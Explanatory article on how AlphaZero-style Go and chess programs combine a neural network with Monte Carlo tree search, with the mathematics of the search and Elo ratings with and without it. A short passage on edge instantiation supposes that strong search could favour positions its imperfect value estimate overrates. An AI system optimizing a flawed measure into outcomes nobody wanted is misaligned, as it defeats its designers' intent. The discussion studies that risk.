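# Game-playing AI with and without search: what the same network does in chess and Go

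## How one network can play with or without search

The computer programs AlphaGo Zero and KataGo play the board game Go, and Leela Chess Zero plays chess. All three combine a neural network with a tree search. The neural network is a large mathematical function that takes in a board position and outputs numbers. Its many adjustable values, called weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer. The tree search tries possible continuations of the game and compares where they lead.

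The network can play without search because it gives every legal move a probability, and the program can play the most probable one. With search, the same network guides the program through thousands of continuations before the program chooses a move. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference in play comes from the search.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player removes the opponent's stones by surrounding them completely. At the end, each player scores a point for every intersection their stones occupy or enclose, and the second player gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points, for moving second. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of about 10¹⁷² possible positions. No computer can work through every position in Go or chess, so a program has to judge unfinished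 games.

### Two outputs from one network

The program first has to turn the board into numbers that the network can process. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how this works in AlphaZero, the program that extended DeepMind's Go method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. For chess, the input is a stack of 119 grids of eight by eight squares. One grid marks the pawns of the player to move, another marks that player's knights, and so on for the pieces of both sides. Further grids cover the preceding positions and special rules such as castling. The network processes the whole stack and splits at the end into two outputs, called heads.

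The policy head gives each legal move a probability. In Go it covers 362 options, one for each intersection plus the option to pass. In Leela Chess Zero it covers 1,862 moves, and during play the program discards the illegal ones and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. Because of how the network is trained, a probability of 40% means roughly that 40% of a full search would go to that move, not that the move has a 40% chance of winning.

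The value head estimates who will win. AlphaZero's gives a single number between −1, a certain loss for the player to move, and 1, a certain win. Leela Chess Zero's gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The search still needs one number, and Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* gives the simplest method, which is to subtract the probability of a loss from the probability of a win. A position with a 50% chance of a win, 40% of a draw and 10% of a loss has a value of 0.4.

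Raw policy play takes each move straight from the policy head. Leela Chess Zero searches by default, but its *Overview* also lists a "policyhead" mode, in which the engine runs the network once, on the current position, and returns the move with the highest probability.

### One visit of the tree search

Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, uses a bishop sacrifice called the Greek gift to show what search adds. In his example, material is equal and White has perhaps a little more space, so a player who judges the position without calculating would give White a slight edge. A player who calculates finds that White can give up a bishop for the pawn in front of Black's king and follow with a knight check, after which White either mates or wins material whatever Black does. The positions at the end of those lines are easy to judge, so this player concludes that White has a big advantage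 rather than a slight edge.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) does this kind of revision mechanically. It builds a tree in which each node is a position and each branch is a legal move. The tree starts with only the current position, called the root. Each visit, or pass of the search through the tree, adds about one position and has four steps.

1. The program walks down the tree. At every position it already holds, it picks a move and follows it, until it picks a move whose resulting position is not yet in the tree. A formula makes the picks, favouring moves that have led to good results so far, moves to which the policy head gave a high probability, and moves with few visits. When it is the opponent's turn, the program picks what looks good for the opponent.
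2. The program adds the new position to the tree.
3. The network evaluates the new position. The value head estimates who will win from there, and the policy head supplies a probability for each move that could come next. These probabilities are the priors, and later walks use them when they pass through. If the game is over at the new position, the rules give the result and the program does not need the network.
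4. The program passes the result back up the path to the root. Every position on the path keeps a count of its visits and an average of all the evaluations below it. Suppose that nine visits through some move have given an average of 0.2 and that the tenth runs into something nasty, worth −0.8. The average drops to 0.1, and the next walk is a little less likely to go the same way.

The program repeats this until it has used up its search budget, then plays the move at the root with the most visits. Visit counts are a more reliable guide than averages because a move with a high average after three visits may have had three lucky evaluations, whereas a move can collect hundreds of visits only if it keeps looking good as the program examines the replies to it. Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero play the most visited move in matches. During training, it chose moves at random in proportion to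 their visits, so that the games varied.

The "Monte Carlo" in Monte Carlo tree search is left over from older Go programs, which judged a position by playing thousands of random games from it to the end and counting who won. AlphaZero, KataGo and Leela Chess Zero judge positions with the network's value head instead of random games.

A program can search more or less with the same network by changing the number of visits per move. With one visit, the tree contains only the current position, so the program chooses its move from the priors alone. Wu (2019) therefore treats one visit per turn as equivalent to using the policy directly in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo. AlphaZero made 800 visits per move in its training games. In its chess match against Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, it searched about 80,000 positions a second with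 a minute for each move, or nearly five million positions per move. Wang and colleagues ran KataGo at up to ten million visits per move.

### How self-play trains both heads

The network learns from games that the program plays against itself, a method called self-play. AlphaZero started with random weights, so its first games were close to random too. In each game, the program searched before every move, for both sides, and stored how the search had divided its visits among the legal moves. Once the game was over, it also stored who had won. Training then adjusted the weights to bring the policy head's probabilities closer to the division of visits and the value head's estimate closer to the result. The adjusted network guided the search in the next games, and the cycle repeated.

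Silver and colleagues write the quantity that training makes as small as possible like this:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*m*) log *p*(*m*) + *c*‖θ‖²

*z* is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and *v* is the value head's estimate of it, so the first term grows as the estimate gets further from the result. In the middle term, π(*m*) is the share of the search's visits that went to move *m*, and *p*(*m*) is the policy head's probability for that move. The sum runs over all moves, and the term is smallest when the two sets of numbers agree. The last term penalizes very large weights θ, and the constant *c* sets how strongly.

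The loop works because the search usually evaluates moves more accurately than the policy head did before the search began. The policy head is trained to match the search's result, and the next search starts from there and improves on it again. Training a network to give in one pass the answer that a search would have computed is an example of amortization, in which the program does the searching during training so that it needs very little computation later. The policy head's first guess is therefore a compressed record of many earlier searches.

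Wu notes that a short search mostly repeats the priors, so the policy head learns little from it. Long searches slow the games down, which leaves the value head with less to learn from, because each game gives it only one result. KataGo therefore runs a full search on a quarter of the turns, capped at 600 positions at first and 1,000 later, and trains only on those turns. On the other turns it caps the search at 100 positions, later 200, so it gets through more games. During training, both KataGo and AlphaZero also mix random noise into the priors at the root, and in KataGo the noise makes up a quarter of the mixture. Without something like this, the search might never try a good move that the policy head had rated very low, and the network would never learn that the move was good.

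### From AlphaGo to Leela Chess Zero

In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program known to have beaten a professional Go player on the full-sized board. Its policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved through self-play. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone. Later that year, AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to chess, shogi and Go, with a separately trained network for each game and no knowledge beyond the rules.

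DeepMind did not release these programs, so outsiders built their own. David Wu's KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors, using about a fiftieth of ELF's computation. Wu published the code and the trained networks. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project, adapted the Go program Leela Zero to chess, and volunteers' computers play its training games. Anyone can download KataGo or Leela Chess Zero and compare how it plays with one visit and with a million.

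### Recognizing a good move and comparing outcomes

Klein recounts a story from Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, the author of the chess program Shredder. Shredder made a bad move in certain positions, and Meyer-Kahlen asked a strong player what was wrong with it, hoping to program a fix. The player answered, "Nah, you just don't play like that." The player was surely right, but a programmer could not turn that answer into code.

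A network playing from its raw policy chooses heuristically. It judges a move by its likeness to earlier cases, without working out what would follow. Tree search optimizes by comparing the predicted outcomes of several options and taking the option with the best one. The Leela engine also has a "valuehead" mode that falls between the two. It optimizes, but only by evaluating every position one move ahead and playing the move that leads to the best one.

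Playing with search differs from playing without it in how the program picks its move, but the distinction is less clear inside the network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report signs in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela's network represents future moves within a single pass, so its raw policy may be more than rules of thumb. The search spends most of its visits on moves with high priors and can leave a move with a tiny prior almost unexamined, so it is not a pure optimizer.

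Edge instantiation is the well-known tendency of strong optimization to land on extreme solutions that meet the stated goal but not the intended one. A well-travelled friend asked for a cheap flight to Lisbon will probably suggest an ordinary flight at a decent price, based on what has worked before. Sorting ten thousand itineraries by price gives the traveller exactly what they asked for, but the cheapest flight leaves at four in the morning, changes twice and includes an overnight wait in an airport. The more itineraries the website compares, the cheaper the top result, and the more likely it is that the saving sacrifices something the traveller cared about but forgot to mention.

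Worries about strong optimizers in AI rest on a similar distinction. A system that acts on learned habits should stay fairly close to the behaviour it learned from, while a system that compares a huge number of options against an imperfect measure may settle on one that scores well but that nobody would have wanted. Go and chess programs have a clear goal, winning, but their search seldom reaches the end of the game, so it mostly compares the value head's imperfect estimates. A search for high estimates could end up favouring positions the value head overrates. It could also catch errors that a first guess misses, as the calculating player does with the Greek gift. If the worries carry over to these programs, play with search should look stranger and less human than play from the raw policy, and should go wrong in ways caused by the optimizing itself.

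## How tree search turns a first guess into a choice

The formula that picks the moves on each visit gives every legal move a score. The program follows the move with the highest one and works out the scores afresh the next time it passes through. AlphaZero and its successors use versions of this formula:

score(*a*) = Q(*a*) + *c* · P(*a*) · √N / (1 + *n*(*a*))

Q(*a*) is the average of all evaluations so far from visits through move *a*, from the point of view of the player to move. P(*a*) is the move's prior, *n*(*a*) is its number of visits, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from this position. The programmers choose the constant *c*, which was 1.1 in the first version of KataGo.

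Everything after Q in the formula is a bonus. It starts out large for a move with a high prior, shrinks each time the program visits that move, and grows slowly while the program visits others, so a neglected move's score rises until the program tries it again. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, traces the formula to UCB1, an older rule for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. UCB1 has no prior, and its bonus grows much more slowly, with √(log N) instead of √N. Mathematicians derived UCB1 from a proof, but AlphaZero's version seems to have come from trial and error.

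A move with no visits has no average. According to *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022), AlphaZero scores such a move as 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as a certain loss, so its first visit depends entirely on the bonus.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the policy head gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Every visit to A returns 0.50, every visit to B 0.52 and every visit to C 0.60, and *c* is 2. C is the best move, but the program doesn't try it until about the 58th visit, because until then C's bonus is smaller than the scores of A and B. After that visit, C's score jumps and it quickly gets several more visits.

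After 100 visits, say that A has had 66, B has had 26 and C has had 8. The scores are then:

- A: 0.50 + 2 × 0.70 × 10 / 67 = 0.709
- B: 0.52 + 2 × 0.25 × 10 / 27 = 0.705
- C: 0.60 + 2 × 0.05 × 10 / 9 = 0.711

The next visit goes to C. That brings C's score down to 0.70, so A gets the visit after that.

### What the visits add up to

The formula only ever picks the next visit, so it isn't obvious where the visits will end up. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the program is approximately solving an optimization problem. The share of visits that each move gets approaches the set of probabilities *y* that makes this quantity as large as possible:

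*q*·*y* − λ · KL(P, *y*), where λ = *c* · √N / (|A| + N)

The first part, *q*·*y*, is the average value the program would get if it chose its move at random with probabilities *y*. Maximizing this part alone would put all the probability on the move with the highest Q. KL(P, *y*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum over all moves of P(*a*) · log(P(*a*) / *y*(*a*)). It is zero when *y* equals the prior, and it becomes very large if *y* gives almost no probability to a move with a high prior probability. λ sets the weight of this penalty, which is a form of regularization, and |A| is the number of legal moves.

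In the three-move example, keeping the prior unchanged gives an average value of 0.510 and no penalty. Putting 98% on C and 1% on each of the others raises the average value to 0.598, but the divergence is about 3.6. After 100 visits, λ is 0.19, so the penalty is about 0.70, far more than the 0.088 gain in value. After a million visits, λ is 0.002 and the penalty is 0.007, so putting 98% on C is better than keeping the prior.

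The best *y* has a short formula:

*y*(*a*) = λ · P(*a*) / (α − *q*(*a*))

α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, point out that these probabilities are essentially the division of visits at which every move has the same score. In the example, α is 0.708 after 100 visits, and the three scores above are all within 0.004 of it. Whenever one move's score rises above the rest, the program visits that move and its score falls back.

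Because the penalty grows without limit as a move's share of visits approaches zero, the search never stops trying a move with a nonzero prior probability. Frankston and Howard show this with two slot machines, one that wins 60% of the time and one that wins 40%. The program keeps returning to the worse machine, but that machine's share of visits shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

Visits come in whole numbers, so the match with *y* is only approximate. If the best *y* stays fixed while visits accumulate, Grill and colleagues prove that no move's share (counting one extra visit for each move) is off by more than (|A| − 1) / (|A| + N). With three moves and 100 visits, that is about 0.02. On an empty Go board, with 362 options and 100 visits, it is 0.78, which is too loose to be informative. The result is therefore useful once the visits far outnumber the legal moves. Then λ falls roughly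 as *c*/√N, and the prior matters less as visits accumulate.

### The same three moves with more search

Working out *y* for the three-move example at different visit counts gives these shares:

| Visits | λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | – | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
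| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The program plays the most visited move, which is A after 100 visits and C after 10,000, with the two about equal at around 1,000. The policy head gave C a probability of one in twenty, but C ends up with the most visits because its value is higher by 0.08 to 0.10. B is slightly better than A but never gets the most visits, because by the time the search is long enough to outweigh the higher probability the policy head gave A, C has more visits than either.

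The example holds the values fixed to isolate the effect of the visit count. In a real search the values change too, and sometimes this accounts for most of the change in the choice. Frankston and Howard illustrate this with a small one-player game. Going left ends the game with a reward of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, where left gives −3 and right gives 2. A player who expects to choose at random at the second step would value going right at −0.5 and take the 1. Frankston and Howard search the game with a variant of tree search that applies Grill's formula at every position. With about 1,000 visits and no initial preference, 99.6% of the weight at the second choice ends up on the option worth 2. The value of going right rises to 1.98, and 98.4% of the weight at the first choice goes there.

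Ordinary tree search reaches the same result more gradually. Q is an average over all visits, including early ones that followed bad lines before the program found the good reply. Grill and colleagues note that this leaves the estimates at the root slightly too low.

When a network evaluates the positions, more visits help only if they reach new ones. Older Go programs could play another hundred random games from the same position and get a better estimate of it. But a network gives the same number every time, as Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026) stress in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search*, so evaluating a position again does not average out the error.

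### A dial from the prior to the argmax

λ depends on both *c* and the visit count, so changing either one adjusts how closely the search follows the prior. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) explain that, for a fixed number of visits, the search reproduces the prior when *c* is huge. When *c* is close to zero, it picks the move with the highest estimated value, whatever the prior was. They start from a network trained to predict human moves and use *c* to keep the search close to human play.

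Quadrupling the visits weakens the penalty about as much as halving *c*. In the three-move example, 100 visits with *c* = 0.2 would put about 80% on C, the same as 10,000 visits with *c* = 2. But the first program would have looked at perhaps 80 positions after C, and the second at about 8,000. Using a low *c* with few visits means trusting early estimates, which is reasonable only if the value head is very accurate.

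AlphaZero used 800 visits per move in training and nearly five million against Stockfish, and the network's prior probabilities matter much less at the higher count. If a chess position has only two moves with any real prior probability, one with 90% and the other with 10%, then with *c* = 2 the less likely move needs a value about 0.11 higher, on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to 1, to get half of 800 visits. To get half of five million, it needs a value only 0.0014 higher. With that many visits, the prior affects almost nothing except which moves get examined early, and a tiny difference between the two estimated values settles the choice.

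As visits increase, the program shifts gradually from relying on its first guess to optimizing. The move it plays can change abruptly, as in the example at about 1,000 visits, but each move's share changes smoothly. The formula also uses the values without checking them. If C's 0.60 were a mistake that the positions further down the tree failed to correct, extra visits would still push the program toward C.

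### When a short search makes things worse

A short search can do worse than the prior, as an example from Danihelka and colleagues shows. Three moves are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the policy head gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A program that draws its move at random from those probabilities gets 0.2 on average. If it instead examines the two most probable moves and plays the better one, it always gets 0, because it never examines the move worth 1.

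A raw policy that always plays its top move would also score 0 here, so the short search would do no worse in a match. It does harm in training, because the policy head learns to copy the search. If the search never tries the third move, training lowers that move's probability, and the next search is even less likely to try it. AlphaZero's random noise at the root is meant to prevent this, but Danihelka and colleagues argue that noise can also make a good policy worse.

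Grill and colleagues give further reasons to distrust visit counts in a short search. When the program discovers a promising move late, the move needs many more visits before the counts reflect its promise. With five visits, the only possible shares are multiples of a fifth. They replaced the visit counts with the exact *y* from their formula, both for choosing moves and for training. They tested this on Atari games and simulated robots with MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns the rules of its environment instead of being given them. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the exact version was much better than visit counts with 5 visits per move, and the two performed similarly from about 24 visits onward.

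Danihelka and colleagues go further and guarantee an improvement, provided that the values are correct. Their method adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each move's prior, which makes the move with the highest sum a random draw from the prior. The program examines the few moves with the highest sums, adds a term to each sum that increases with the move's value, and plays the move with the highest total. It switches away from the randomly drawn move only for one with a higher value, so on average it can't do worse than the prior. In the counterexample, the winning third move is among the two examined moves about 49% of the time instead of never.

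On a 9×9 Go board, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer visits per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with 2. On the full board with 400 visits, the Gumbel version matched or beat the ordinary one. Danihelka and colleagues say that AlphaZero works well when it has plenty of visits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says a provable improvement over the prior is unusual among variants of tree search.

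Newer variants try to account for how reliable each value is. Weichart's version gives a larger bonus to moves whose evaluations have varied a lot, and it matched or beat the standard rule across several benchmarks. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) modifies the Gumbel method, which weights values according to how many visits the most visited move has had. The modified method instead weights each move's value according to its own uncertainty, so a high value based on three visits counts for less than the same value based on three hundred.

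The researchers trained five networks per method on 9×9 Go and compared them by Elo, a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. The new rule gained about 108 points over the Gumbel version. With an extra network output that estimates the value of each move, it gained 277, enough to win about 83% of games. With the network held fixed, the version with the extra output was the strongest in 9×9 Go and chess at every search length they tested.

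Their formula reduces to picking the highest-valued move (the argmax) only when the values contain no error and the penalty for leaving the prior goes to zero. As long as the values are uncertain, a program should keep some of its first guess to get the best result. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* notes that improving a policy according to the search's approximate values does not guarantee that it improves in the actual game.

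### The raw policy as a record of past searches

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, contrasts amortized optimization with direct optimization, in which a system searches for the highest-scoring option each time it faces a problem. Tree search is direct optimization, at least when it has many visits, and the policy head of a self-play network is amortized.

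The three-move example shows how much optimization training can put into the weights. Suppose the program searches the position with 100 visits, training makes the policy head match the resulting visit shares exactly, and the next search uses those shares as its priors. The values of moves A, B and C stay at 0.50, 0.52 and 0.60. The policy head gives the moves 0.65, 0.26 and 0.09 after one round, and 0.51, 0.25 and 0.24 after three. After five rounds, it gives them 0.34, 0.19 and 0.47, so the policy now plays C without search.

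A single search of 100 visits would not have chosen C from the original priors. The five short searches moved the program further than one search of 1,000 visits would have, because each one started from the result of the last. AlphaZero's training repeated this loop over many games, although much less neatly. A real network uses the same weights for all positions, so it matches each search only roughly, and its values change as it learns.

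Raw policy play is not a baseline without search, because the policy network compresses the results of many earlier short searches. Comparing it with a search of a million visits is therefore a comparison between those results and one long, fresh search of the current position. The raw policy can't work out anything about that position beyond what fits into one pass through the network, but a move it plays may well be one that only a search could have found in the first place.

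A network trained only on human games would come closer to a search-free baseline. The Maia chess networks, which Jacob and colleagues used in their experiments, learned to imitate human players this way. Even these networks contain some amortized search, because those players were looking ahead when they chose their moves.

The policy head learns from searches run during training, which affects what comparing play with and without search can show about strong optimization. If those searches kept favouring positions that the value head overrated, the policy head would have learned to favour them too. Any move from the raw policy, odd or sensible, could then be a result of that earlier optimization, so we can't tell from how a move looks whether it came from a heuristic or an optimizer.

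## How strong the network is without search

The policy head has learned from the results of many searches, so a program can play well without running one. The usual measure of how well is the Elo rating. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the higher-rated player should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, a lead of 200 points 76%, and a lead of 400 points 91%. Only the differences mean anything. Whoever sets up a pool of players has to give one of them a number, and the other ratings follow from the results. One of the chess networks below has a rating of 2,895 in one pool and 2,299 in another.

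### Three ways to choose a move without a tree

The cheapest way is to play the policy head's top move, which takes one pass through the network.

A program can also play the move that leads to the best position according to the value head, as in Leela's "valuehead" mode. This takes one network pass per legal move, or 20 to 30 passes in a typical chess position.

The third way is to train a network to score moves directly. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues did this for chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took 10 million human games from Lichess, a chess website, and ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the winning percentage Stockfish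 gives a move in a given position. Their largest version has 270 million weights.

The transformer splits the range of winning percentages from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and gives each bin a probability. The program averages over the bins to get an expected winning percentage, repeats this for every legal move, and plays the move with the highest one. It therefore compares options only one move deep. This is also amortization, but the network learns from Stockfish instead of from its own search.

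### KataGo from no search to 512 visits

DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero rated the program's network at 3,055 without search, as Wang and colleagues report. That is close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the early version of AlphaGo that beat the professional Fan Hui. With search, AlphaGo Zero had reached about 4,500 after three days of training, so search added well over 1,000 points.

Wang and colleagues worked out a more detailed curve for KataGo. They put its strongest network at the time, playing without search, at about 2,738 on the scale of goratings.org, a site that rates professional Go players. The top human had 3,845. Nobody had played that network against enough rated professionals to measure this directly, so they chained several results together:

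1. ELF OpenGo, with 80,000 visits per move, had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. Wang and colleagues assume that it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, which puts it at 4,245 or higher.
2. A later ELF network was about 150 points stronger, and the best KataGo network of 2019 was about as strong as that. This gives the 2019 network 4,395 with 80,000 visits.
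3. Cutting the 2019 network from 80,000 visits to 1,600 should cost it about 834 points.
4. The newer network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against the 2019 network with 1,600 visits, which puts it another 823 points lower.

The first step is partly a guess, because it assumes a 90% win rate and twenty wins in a row are only enough to be confident of about 83%. But ELF may have been much stronger than assumed, which would raise every rating in the chain. The chain also assumes that rating differences add up across opponents. When Wang and colleagues used similar reasoning to estimate AlphaZero's strength in Go with 800 visits, they got 3,174, 3,419 or 3,813, depending on which opponent they started from. I would not trust the 2,738 to be accurate to within a few hundred points.

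Slightly older KataGo networks also played without search on KGS, an online Go server, and ranked between 31st and 35th there, among people who were in the European top 100. Online rankings are a rough guide to strength because people concentrate less than in tournaments, some cheat with programs, and a human can play the same bot repeatedly until they find a way to beat it.

Wang and colleagues describe the network without search as "competitive with top professionals" in one part of the main text, comparable to a top-100 European player in another, and a weak professional in the appendix. The last two descriptions are compatible, but the first is hard to reconcile with their own rating estimate of 2,738, because a player with that rating would score about 0.2% against the world's top player.

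A search of 8 visits per move raises the same network's rating by about 325 points to 3,063, which is within the world's top 500. Wang and colleagues consider it superhuman beyond 128 visits. With 512 visits, its rating is 4,500, about 1,762 points higher than without search and more than 600 points above the best human.

On their graph, the rating rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of visits doubles, but the first few doublings seem to add less. The three doublings from 1 visit to 8 add about 108 points each, and the six from 8 to 512 add about 240 each. This fits Wu's observation that a short search mostly repeats the priors, so the first few visits rarely change the move.

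### Chess ratings without search

Ruoss and colleagues played their transformers against AlphaZero and a Leela network in a tournament, with 400 games per pairing. They ran AlphaZero and Leela with the policy head only, with the value head only, and with tree search at 400 visits per move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) and *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested newer Leela networks without search. All three papers fix the rating of Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-weight transformer at 2,299, so their ratings are at least nominally on the same scale.

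| Network | Tested by | Policy head | Value head | 400 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Ruoss and colleagues | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela, T82 | Ruoss and colleagues | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Leela, convolutional | Monroe and colleagues | 2,096 | 2,168 | – |
| Leela, 240M transformer | Monroe and Chalmers | 2,347 | 2,385 | – |
| Leela, 191M transformer | Monroe and colleagues | 2,374 | 2,466 | – |

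Trying every move with the value head beats the policy head for every network, by 38 to 215 points. On hard chess puzzles, Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) puts the typical advantage at about 150 points. Trying every move takes about twenty times the computation of using the policy head. Tree search with 400 visits is a good deal stronger still. With it, Leela's T82 network gains 566 points over its policy head, enough to score about 96% against itself without search.

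Raw policy ratings for Leela range from about 2,100 to nearly 2,400, and most of that difference comes from which network is used. In a tournament run by Monroe and colleagues, the 191-million-weight transformer rated 278 points higher than the convolutional network, although the two are almost the same size. A convolutional network builds up its picture of the board from neighbouring squares, which suits chess badly because a bishop can affect play from the opposite corner.

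Ruoss and colleagues describe T82 as a convolutional network with 768 filters and 15 blocks. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies a Leela network that is also called T82 and also has 768 and 15 in its name, but that network is a transformer. If they are the same network, the transformer architecture would explain why T82 does nearly 200 points better than the convolutional network in the table.

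Ratings vary partly because they depend on the pool of opponents. Monroe and Chalmers list AlphaZero's policy head at 1,620, citing Ruoss and colleagues, whose current table lists it at 1,777. Against other bots on Lichess, the T82 network was rated 2,224 with its policy head and 2,318 with its value head. Its Lichess rating of 2,620 is for play with 400 visits of search.

Results can also depend on temperature, which sets how randomly a program draws from the policy head's probabilities. At a temperature near zero, the program always plays the top move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) includes an endgame position in which a Leela network puts 68.7% on the only move that gives checkmate at once and 26.6% on a harmless check. A program that plays the top move always gives checkmate here, but one that draws from the probabilities misses it almost a third of the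 time. Temperature probably explains little of the spread in the table, because these tests used the top move. On Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues added a little randomness in the first five moves so that opponents couldn't replay a game they had already won.

A network without search takes the same fraction of a second per move whether the game lasts five minutes or five hours. Its human opponents play better with more time, so its rating is higher in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, than in longer games.

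### Does any of this amount to grandmaster strength?

Against humans on Lichess, the 270-million-weight transformer reached a blitz rating of 2,895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Against bots it reached 2,299. The researchers suggest that the ratings differ because humans resign lost positions while bots play on, because the two pools of players hardly mix and so their ratings drift apart, and because bots punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

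Resigning matters because the network has trouble finishing won games. When it rates several moves as near-certain wins, their scores barely differ, and it may keep switching plans. To reduce this problem, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to check the scores whenever the network's top five moves were all above 99%. If Stockfish agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice. The program that earned the 2,895 rating therefore used some search.

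*Skepticism about DeepMind's grandmaster-level chess*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions the bot's Lichess rating of 2,895. Becoming a grandmaster requires a rating of 2,500 from FIDE, the international chess federation, and the poster guessed that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE's, perhaps more near the top. Lichess players also have to seek out bots, so the bot's opponents may not be typical. One of the researchers replied that the bot had lost only 2 of 365 games and had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 at blitz, and the poster conceded. A commenter who plays on Lichess added that most grandmasters there have blitz ratings of 2,600 to 2,800.

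Another commenter asked for games against strong humans at tournament time controls, and that evidence is still missing. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also calls Leela's BT4 network grandmaster-level. Miłosz and colleagues, who work with the same network, avoid the term. They point out that the only evidence against humans is online blitz and a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2,100, and that none of these networks has played at classical time controls. Calling the networks grandmasters at blitz seems fair to me, but their strength in slower games is unknown.

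In the newest comparison, *CHSM8* (2026) rates the strongest chess networks without search (Allie 2.0, Maia-3 and DeepMind's transformers) between 2,230 and 2,580 on a scale anchored to Stockfish.

### How much each extra visit adds in chess

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style network from random weights in two and a half days on eight graphics processors, which cost $43 to rent. He then played the network against Stockfish 13 with five amounts of search.

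| Visits per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy head) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Search adds 1,593 rating points in total, half of them from the first 100 visits. The ratings are rough, since each match had only 100 games and the policy head's rating rose from 1,658 to 1,717 when Stockfish could search 2,000 positions per move instead of 1,000. Braun also ran more of the search in parallel at the highest visit counts, which can make each visit less useful.

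KataGo's curve doesn't flatten like this over the range that Wang and colleagues report. Draws are probably part of the reason. Go games with a half-point bonus can't end in a draw, but strong chess programs draw often. In Braun's match at 100,000 visits against the harder opponent, 56 of the 100 games were drawn, compared with 24 when the policy head played alone. A draw pulls both players' scores toward 50%, so a program has to improve a lot to gain a few points.

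Search also seems to help weaker networks more. Braun's network gained 798 points from 100 visits, AlphaZero's gained 693 from 400, and the much stronger T82 gained 566 from 400. When the policy head already finds most of the good moves, search has less to correct. The rating pools differ, so the exact gains are not directly comparable.

For the same reason, it makes no sense to subtract a raw policy rating from an engine's rating on another list. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 list that rates Leela with full search at 3,444 and Stockfish at 3,652. Leela's newest policy head is rated 2,374 in a pool that contains neither of those versions, so the 1,070-point difference between Leela's two ratings is not meaningful.

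### Buying strength with training instead of search

A developer who wants a stronger program can use more computation for training the network or for choosing each move. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The program MoHex can play Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could measure how far each network fell short of perfect play.

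Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. With search fixed at 64 positions per move, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points between random and perfect play, so a player with twice the training computation of its opponent won about two thirds of the games. On the 9×9 board, Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move and looked for combinations of training and search that gave the same rating.

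Ten times the training computation replaced about 15 times the search computation. In symbols, the search needed to stay at the same strength is proportional to

1 / (training computation)^1.18

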